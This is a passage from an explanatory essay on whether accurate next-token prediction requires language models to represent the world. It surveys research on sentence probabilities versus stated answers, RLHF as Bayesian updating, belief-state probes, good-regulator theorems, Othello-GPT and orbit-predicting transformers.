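| Canberra | 25% | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 25% | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Average | | | 1.50 bits | | 2.57 bits |

ATLAS is right about Australia but much worse at predicting the quizzes. Without further clues, no model can achieve an average loss below 1.5 bits on the quizzes, because the lowest loss comes from matching the frequencies in the text, including its mistakes.

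ATLAS would predict better on a page from an encyclopaedia, so a good text predictor should behave like PUPIL in one context and like ATLAS in the other. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models can do this by inferring what sort of person probably wrote the preceding text. If so, a high probability for "Sydney" doesn't show that the model is wrong about Australia's capital.

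### Predicting the column and predicting the weather

Suppose the columnist is cautious and writes "rain" on 90% of days, although it rains on only 60%. A model that always gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 exactly matches how often she writes it. But if we treat the same 0.9 as a forecast and score it against the weather, its average loss is 1.42 bits, which is worse than the 1-bit loss from giving rain a probability of ½ every day.

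We could instead ask the model whether it will rain and read off the probability of "Yes". That number is still the probability of a piece of text. It is a good forecast of rain only to the extent that the replies in the training text, or the rewards in later training, matched the actual weather.

### Sentence probabilities and stated answers

Researchers can compute the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. They can also ask the model about the sentence. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. In one experiment, they compared a model's probabilities for "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also showed the model both sentences and asked which was better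 English.

The direct probabilities generally did as well as the model's answers or better, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer about a sentence doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammatical pattern, because a correct answer also requires the ability to report it.

Probability is not a measure of grammar, however. According to Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, the probability of a sentence s depends on its possible messages m and on whether the writer expressed the message grammatically (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

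P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m), summed over all m and g.

A language model can assign a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if the grammatical sentence says something unlikely. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about only one moon. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ as little as possible in meaning, such as Hu and Levy's pair about the child.

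Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used pairs of this kind to test 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The models did well by both methods, but often got different pairs right with each. Agreement between the methods was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on direct probabilities, and larger ones did better when the researchers asked them.

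Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random start. The answers contained information about grammar, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than the other model's.

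Training a model to follow instructions can widen the gap between the probabilities it assigns to sentences and its answers about them. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B before and after such training on pairs of sentences, where guessing gets 50% right. Before instruction training, the model favored the grammatical sentence in 77.4% of pairs by probability and 81.1% by its yes-or-no answers. Afterwards, the figures were 58.9% and 88.3%. White and Arase suggest that the probability of a bare sentence may then reflect the format of a dialogue more than grammar. But only Gemma showed this large drop, while the probability scores of the two other models they compared in this way, from the Llama and Qwen families, changed by less than two points.

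Neither reading a model's probabilities directly nor asking the model is always better. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for nearly every model and setting, direct probabilities were less accurate than asking on *scalar inference*, the step from "some of the guests left" to "not all of them did".

The activations may contain information about grammar that neither method shows clearly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on ordinary English sentences and copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did, but was worse at separating plausible from implausible ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe scored 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with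 0.66 for the probabilities, where 0.5 is chance. The information can therefore be decoded from the activations, but this does not show whether the network uses it.

These results concern language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on whether models can report their internal states more generally is mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted known patterns into models' activations and asked the models about them, and the models sometimes answered accurately.

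### What reinforcement learning does to prediction

Most models that people use have been trained further by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts, a separate reward model learns which text they prefer, and the language model learns to write text that the reward model scores highly, rather than to match the next word of an existing text.

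If reward were all that counted, the best strategy would be to produce only the text with the highest reward. Developers often prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

J = E[r(x)] − β D(π, π₀).

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward for the texts x that the model writes, π is the model in training, π₀ is the pretrained model, D measures how far apart the two are, and β is the weight of the penalty. The model that maximises J gives each text the probability

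π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the quiz example, let PUPIL be the pretrained model, with a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the other cities.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUPIL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After training with β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| After training with β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| After training without a penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |

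As long as there is a penalty, Sydney stays exactly twice as probable as Melbourne, because both earn the same reward and the ratio between them still comes from the pupils' habits. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, with the reward as the evidence. In this sense the trained model still predicts how a text would continue, given that the text is of the kind that earns rewards.

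That describes the ideal result of training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

Measurements also show that RLHF changes what models predict well. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after RLHF. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting text from all nine collections tested, including conversations with chat assistants, and retraining them on those collections did not close the gap. But they were much better at predicting their own writing, where their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the models without RLHF. These are old models, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

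When a program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, those probabilities are also the program's chances of writing each word. PUPIL's 0.5 for "Sydney" might be a bad estimate of what other pupils will write, but it is exactly the program's chance of writing "Sydney". After reinforcement learning, the probabilities may no longer estimate what appears in any body of text, in which case they describe only the model's own behaviour.

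Reinforcement learning can also train a model to forecast. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how a computer would respond to commands, which raised its accuracy on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting a message. The model worked out in its written reasoning that changing the routing settings alone would not help, because the server checks whether the recipient exists before it looks up the route. It changed the list of recipients instead. The model's prediction about the routing settings is a forecast about an event, since running the command would show whether it was right.

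### "It only predicts the next token"

Many people conclude from how language models work that they cannot represent or understand anything. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. A system that developers trained for one task does nothing but that task.
3. A system that only predicts the next token does not represent what the text is about, or understand it.

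It follows that the model neither represents nor understands.

The first premise, about training, is true of pretraining but incomplete for most models in use. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare these models to Play-Doh, which a company first sold as a wallpaper cleaner, then as a toy with added colours and moulds after children began to play with it. Later training similarly gives a language model further functions, such as answering questions. A defender of the argument can reply that the model still carries out these functions by producing one token at a time. The comparison helps explain what the model is for but doesn't explain what goes on inside it.

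The second premise confuses the task with the means of doing it. LOOK-UP and EQUATION could have had the same task, naming the distance a ball falls, but they do it by different means. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction.

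The post also describes an experiment at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a plain case of next-token prediction. The network tracks its position in the line with activations that trace a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and it compares lengths by rotating such curves, a method nobody could have inferred from the training objective.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that someone who calls a language model "just" a next-token predictor has no reason to stop at that description, and could equally say that it just multiplies numbers. Both descriptions are true, and neither explains why a model trained on baseball can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg. To explain that, we have to mention what the model has learned about baseball.

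**From prediction to no representation.** Some next-token predictors clearly represent nothing of interest, such as a table that lists which word most often follows which. So prediction *need* not involve representation, but the third premise claims that it never does. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, describes a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. Knowing physics would help a model predict the professor's answer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this kind of argument famous, and some theorems link good prediction to internal states under certain assumptions.

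This argument depends heavily on the word "just". Readers often took an earlier paper by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan to defend the argument, but he explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he did not mean to reduce these systems to next-token prediction. He originally wrote that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

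### What the objection gets right

If the training objective does not determine the mechanism a model learns, it does not guarantee a sophisticated one. Inferring from a low loss on physics text that a network has a model of physics is the same mistake as inferring that it has none. Either conclusion needs evidence about the particular network, or an argument that nothing simpler could have achieved that loss.

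The training task also affects how models behave. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes the strengths and failures of language models to the task, the training text and the design of the network. Hu and Levy report its finding that models' responses depend heavily on how probable the words are, even in tasks where this should not matter. For example, a person applying a simple cipher to a sentence does not need the sentence to be common.

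Next-token prediction also rewards guessing. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example "I went out with my friend Mr." Without further clues, the best guess at the next word is a common surname such as Smith. A model that gives such surnames the most probability is predicting well, even though it has no information about who the friend is. Later training can teach the model to say that the name is unknown, but the pretraining loss has no separate reward for declining to guess.

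Finally, Shanahan describes the "bare-bones" model as a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities, which does nothing until someone builds a system around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetic databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. "It only predicts the next token" may therefore describe the bare function fairly but GeneGPT poorly.

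### Prediction in theories of the brain

In neuroscience, *predictive processing* is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed much of the mathematics, and the philosopher Andy Clark has done much to explain and defend the theory.

Suppose you pick up a carton of milk that you expect to weigh 300 grams. Your brain uses this estimate to predict the signals from your arm, but the signals that arrive fit a carton of 500 grams. The mismatch between the predicted and actual signals is a *prediction error*. Your brain then revises its estimate, weighting the earlier estimate and the signals by how reliable it takes each to be. If it treats the signals as three times as reliable, the new estimate is (1 × 300 + 3 × 500) / 4 = 450 grams.

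A prediction in this sense comes, by definition, from an internal estimate of something in the world. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Wikipedia definition in which the brain uses a "mental model" to predict its input. The estimate of 300 grams is about the carton, affects what the brain does next, and is wrong, so it meets the stricter accounts' requirements for representation. A brain that predicts in this way therefore represents things, but it could also represent something, such as a childhood holiday, without deriving any prediction from it.

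We can't extend this conclusion to language models just because we also say they predict. A language model predicts in the sense that it outputs probabilities, whatever produces them. In predictive processing, errors guide the brain while it perceives, whereas a language model's training algorithm computes the loss, and the weights stay fixed after training. No part of the standard design compares the trained model's probabilities with the token that follows, although a network might learn to do something similar in its activations. Astral Codex Ten calls next-token prediction a very close but not exact analogue of what the brain does. That similarity is a reason to look for internal estimates in language models, but researchers still have to find them.

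Friston's theory of *active inference* extends the idea to action. A prediction error can disappear because the brain revises its estimate, or because the person acts to make the prediction true. Someone reaching for the milk predicts feeling the carton in their hand, and moves until they feel it. "Predicts" here means something close to "intends". Korbak and colleagues cite active inference as a framework that treats an agent as a model that generates outcomes, and they see a language model after reinforcement learning with a penalty the same way. *Predictive Minds* (2023) applies the theory to language models directly, and its subtitle calls them "atypical" active inference agents.

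Philosophers disagree about whether predictive processing involves representations. Some take Friston's equations to describe how an organism stays in balance with its surroundings without any internal picture of them, much as a thermostat does. If they are right, even a brain could reduce its prediction errors without representing its surroundings.

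## Whether accurate prediction requires representation

A system can predict without representing what it predicts. For example, a table that lists the most common next word after each word can predict text this way. But it predicts badly, and very accurate prediction might still require representation.

### Two histories with the same next symbol

Imagine a source that repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin toss. It might produce 010011010. A predictor is given this rule but starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. The source is always in one of three hidden states, ZERO, ONE or COIN, named for what it will produce next. Statisticians call this kind of source a *hidden Markov model*.

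The predictor's *belief state* is its probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this source as an example and give the rule for updating a belief state:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Here η is the list of probabilities before the new symbol, x is the symbol, and η′ is the list afterwards. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance that the source produces x while moving from one hidden state to another. The **1** is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

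At the start, each hidden state has a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first symbol is 1. ONE always produces a 1, which contributes ⅓, and COIN does so half of the time, which contributes ⅙. Dividing by the total of ½ gives a probability of ⅔ that the process just left ONE and is now in COIN, and ⅓ that it just left COIN and is now in ZERO. If the second symbol is 0, these two possibilities contribute equally, so the predictor gives even odds to ZERO and ONE for the next state.

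| Symbols so far | ZERO | ONE | COIN | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The histories 10 and 01 give the same odds for the next symbol, so a predictor that treats them alike predicts that symbol just as well as one that distinguishes them. If that symbol is 0, the histories become 100 and 010, and the source must then produce a 1 after the first and a 0 after the second. A predictor that has merged the two histories can only give even odds, so it loses one bit on a symbol it could have predicted with certainty.

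A predictor that reads one symbol at a time and keeps only a running summary has to separate any two histories that lead to different futures, or its loss will be higher than necessary. This is the best argument that accurate prediction requires internal states of a particular kind, and it is a proof for predictors of this design. It is less conclusive for transformers, the design behind most language models, because they can look back at earlier tokens and don't have to keep everything in a summary.

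Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden Markov sources and used linear regression to read the belief states from the activations. One source had three hidden states and three symbols. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the researchers recovered the same fractal from the final layer's 64 activations. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, so the regression had not simply imposed the expected shape on the activations.

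Another source produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The regression could recover these states from the activations of all the layers together, but not from any single layer. The distances between the recovered states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network evidently kept information about later symbols that made no difference to its next prediction.

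These networks read sources with at most five hidden states. The regression is a probe, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the belief states to update their predictions. The result for the second source is especially hard to interpret because the probe read all the layers at once, which no part of a transformer does. They also mention that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the second source perfectly, although its belief states are not linearly readable. Even perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear format found in the trained networks.

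### From good regulators to general agents

Conant and Ashby (1970) make a much older argument, based on control, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy H(Z), so that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They prove that the actions of the *simplest* optimal regulator are given by a mapping h: S → R from the system's states.

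Suppose a heating system must keep a house at a constant temperature. If it sometimes ran high and sometimes low in the same weather, and this produced different temperatures in the house, it could make the temperature more constant by favouring one setting. All the settings that an optimal system uses in a given kind of weather must therefore produce the same temperature. The simplest optimal system uses only one of them, so its setting is a function of the weather.

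The paper's title is a stronger claim than this. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, but consider them unnecessarily complex. They also use the word "model" very loosely. If the house is so well insulated that the low setting works in any weather, the simplest optimal system always runs on low, and under the theorem it is still a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, noting that the mapping could assign the same action to every state.

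In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that covers every regulator that can keep a system within set limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them on sensory input. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones to the same regulator. The theorem is too general to show that a thermostat represents the weather in any sense we could check by examining its parts.

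Richens and colleagues assume much more about the agent and can conclude much more. Their environment has finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the current state in full and never acts at random. For any goal of up to n steps, including goals with alternatives, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

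Anyone who can observe this agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has to press a sticky lift button that works 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the button ten times and have it work either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. The better choice is "more than six" when k is 6, with a 65% chance of success, and "at most seven" when k is 7, with a 62% chance. If the robot always chooses well, we can infer from where it switches that the button works about seven times in ten.

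The estimate improves as the agent succeeds at longer goals. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of 100 steps, and at most 0.007 if it can handle goals of 10,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results put no useful limit on these probabilities. They tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average if the agents did well on long goals on average.

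The paper's title, *General agents contain world models*, is true in a weak sense of "contain". The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. We could calculate the transition probabilities from that table, although looking up an action in it wouldn't use them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. This is representation in the sense of information, one of Baker and colleagues' three levels. The theorem also concerns agents that pursue goals, so it doesn't apply to a model that only predicts text.

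Later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, if δ is less than ½. The extended result even covers worlds in which every state looks the same, because the goals are about the hidden states and the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After its first choice, the agent can do no better than move at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the hidden world.

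*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance and comes closer to the argument about 10 and 01. If an agent sees only part of its environment and does well on bets about the future, its memory has to separate histories that lead to clearly different results on those bets. But its memory only has to keep the distinctions that its tasks test. If no task depends on the colour of a door, the agent can do perfectly without any record of the colour. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to an agent that sees only its own history, so anything it has learned about its world has to be in its memory.

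### Predicting from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds one that starts like the present conversation and replies with its next line. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

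We can adapt the machine to prediction by giving it a table of the correct next-token probabilities for every text up to some length. No model could predict those texts better. The machine would have an entry for a text about tomorrow's weather, but nothing in it would stand for rain across different texts.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A table with an entry for every text would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) even for texts of only 18 tokens. Most of these texts are gibberish, but if just two tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 tokens. A language model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers, far too few to store an entry for each.

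The count proves that no actual language model has an entry for every text. Models do well on texts that nobody wrote before, so they must use some regularities. However, the count doesn't show whether those regularities are about the weather, about how people write about the weather, or a mixture. A few million rules of thumb, each covering a common phrase or situation, would also fit in a trillion weights. In small domains, the count doesn't even rule out a table. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions, so a perfect player could easily be a table.

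The count also doesn't refute Block's point, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle, and we can describe it without contradiction. "Predicts perfectly" and "represents the weather" therefore differ in meaning, even if any machine small enough to build would have to represent the weather to predict it perfectly. Because Block's machine just matches strings, its table represents the weather at most in the broad sense of carrying information about it, which the programmers needed to fill the table in.

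### Othello-GPT

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published *Emergent World Representations*, which was for years the standard example of a network that learned to represent a world by predicting sequences. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello, generated by choosing legal moves at random. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, but the moves the network predicted were almost always legal. Othello has roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games, so the network can't have memorised them.

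Probes recovered the contents of each square from the activations with an error of less than 2%. The researchers then changed the activations until the probes decoded a different board, such as one with a single disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. So the network contained information about the board and used it to predict which moves were legal.

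The first probes had to be nonlinear, because linear ones failed to tell black discs from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found later in 2023 that linear probes work well if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. The network already encoded the discs linearly, but the first linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories.

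*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by jylin04, Karvonen and others, found many separate rules in the network for working out the board, each tied to particular squares and recent moves, where a programmer would write one general procedure for flipping discs. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because a network can track the board with a patchwork of rules. But if a *world model* also has to track how states change, it matters whether the rules cover unusual positions, where a patchwork is more likely to fail.

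### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

The best-known evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, about 20 billion tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, and its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that predicts the planet will stay where it is.

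To find out what else the network had learned, the researchers used what they call an *inductive bias probe*. They retrained the network on a small set of examples for a new task and looked at how it generalised to other inputs. Despite its name, the probe is not a classifier that reads activations. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so how the network generalises shows what kind of rule it tends to settle on. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise according to the masses, positions and velocities of the planets.

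The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of those quantities, and retrained a copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

The team also retrained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². The masses of the two bodies are m₁ and m₂, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also ran a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems. Light and heavy planets move around a sun in practically the same way, so it is almost impossible to infer a planet's mass from its path. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each system in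 the test.

They then used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predictions for five random samples, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's force predictions | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | One mass |
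| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | The distance and one mass |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | The distance and one mass |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | One mass |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) | The distance and one mass |

All five equations are nonsense as physics, and three don't include distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

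The result shows that the retrained network's force predictions did not follow the law of gravitation. It doesn't show that the network contained five strange laws, because a program that searches for formulas will always return one, however little pattern there is in the numbers. It also doesn't show that the activations lacked the information needed to calculate the force, because this test measures how a network learns something new, not what its activations contain.

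Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, but the force values were not labelled as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. All three are well behind current models.

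### Enough of the board to move

The same researchers tested networks trained on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained each network on 100 sequences of moves with the label of the board that each sequence leads to. They repeated this with 100 different labellings. There is no right answer for a board outside the examples, so the researchers looked only at which sequences the network treated alike. They used two scores:

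R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A network that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB, so a network needs to do well on both.

The transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer of the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to generalise by board, although its top prediction was almost always legal. It had still learned something useful about boards. When the researchers retrained both networks to identify which colour had more discs, the one with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, and the other 75.4%.

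Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. For pairs of different boards, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. The network was therefore more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves, though it still distinguished many of them.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained networks to output the whole board. They report the results for Mamba, a design that processes a sequence by keeping a running summary of it. The networks often put the wrong disc on some squares, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers say the networks recovered "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves.

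### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to learn about forces partly to the format of its input. The original researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. It never learned this precisely. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens, with an R² of only 0.86. A network without accurate positions can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

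Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet at a time and the same central mass throughout. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise to the past positions during training, which kept small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Accuracy of predicted orbits |
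|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Lower |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Higher |

A network given two positions can work out how fast the planet is moving and use the force to calculate the next position, as Newton would. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler would. Fitting a curve to 100 noisy points is more reliable than calculating a speed from two, which is probably why the networks with longer contexts predicted better.

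These results rest only on linear probes. Liu and colleagues write that the networks with short contexts internally compute gravitational forces, but they did not change the force in the activations to test whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. The central mass was always the same, so the planet's position alone determines the force. Two exact positions also determine the ellipse. Apart from the effect of the noise, both kinds of network therefore received enough information to calculate the force and the ellipse, and the probes measured how easily a linear function could recover each from the activations. An R² of 0.9 for the force also means that most of the information about it was still readable.

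Still, the comparison is useful because both kinds of network predict the same thing. The force was harder to read from the more accurate network, so we can't infer from accuracy alone that a network represents forces. We might infer that it represents something about the orbit, since the ellipse was easy to read from that network. Whether a network also needs Newton's law to understand planetary motion is a separate question.

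### Why the findings seem to conflict

According to Shai and colleagues, the argument about belief states should also apply to board games. In Othello, the board and the player to move determine which moves can follow, so the belief states correspond to boards, and a good predictor of moves should represent them. The interventions on Othello-GPT fit this prediction well. But Vafa and colleagues found networks that tend to treat boards alike if they allow the same next moves. Two such boards usually allow different moves later, so merging them looks like the mistake of merging 10 and 01. A network that really merged them would soon predict illegal moves, but these networks almost never did.

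The two teams measured different things. Regression on activations can find a distinction anywhere in the network, even one the network hardly uses. The inductive bias probe detects only the distinctions that the network relies on when it learns a new task from a hundred examples. A network could therefore have different activations for two boards but give them the same label in a new task.

Where the information sits in the network may also matter. For the source with 36 belief states, the transformer's final layer did not preserve distinctions that were irrelevant to the next symbol. Researchers usually retrain a network by attaching a new output to its final layer. With few examples, the new output may inherit that layer's grouping of boards, which would mostly reflect the next move. This grouping would not hurt the network's move predictions, because a transformer can look back at the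 whole game at every turn. Neither team applied both measures to the same network, so this explanation is untested. Researchers could test it by checking whether a probe of the middle layers can tell apart boards that the network treats alike after retraining.

Nayebi's result suggests another reason. To predict moves, a network needs to keep only the distinctions that affect a current or later move. If a disc can't affect the rest of the game, the network can be wrong about it and still predict moves just as well, but a test of the whole board will count this as an error.

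A probe's score for a concept can remain high while a language model's predictions come to depend less on what the probe reads. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. They measured how well a probe could read each concept and how sensitive the loss was to changes along the directions the probe used. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then fell, while the concept stayed readable.

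### Equal outputs from different internals

Two networks can differ internally even if they produce the same output for every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw pictures by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program made random changes to the networks behind them, over many generations. The researchers trained others in the usual way to reproduce the finished pictures, and the two versions of each picture were practically identical.

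One of the pictures was a skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight typically distorted the picture without regard to its parts. Only the Picbreeder network seems to treat the mouth as a unit. Comparing the pictures wouldn't reveal this difference, because both networks give the right colour for every pixel.

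These networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similarly disorderly internals, but a large model must handle far more varied inputs. Representing the mouth as a unit doesn't help a network that only has to reproduce one skull. On Picbreeder, visitors may have favoured networks whose random variations still looked like faces, and such networks are more likely to have a part that controls the mouth.

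## What it takes to understand something

Two networks can produce the same image of a skull even when only one represents the mouth as a unit. Whether that network understands faces better depends on what understanding is, and philosophers have defended very different accounts of it.

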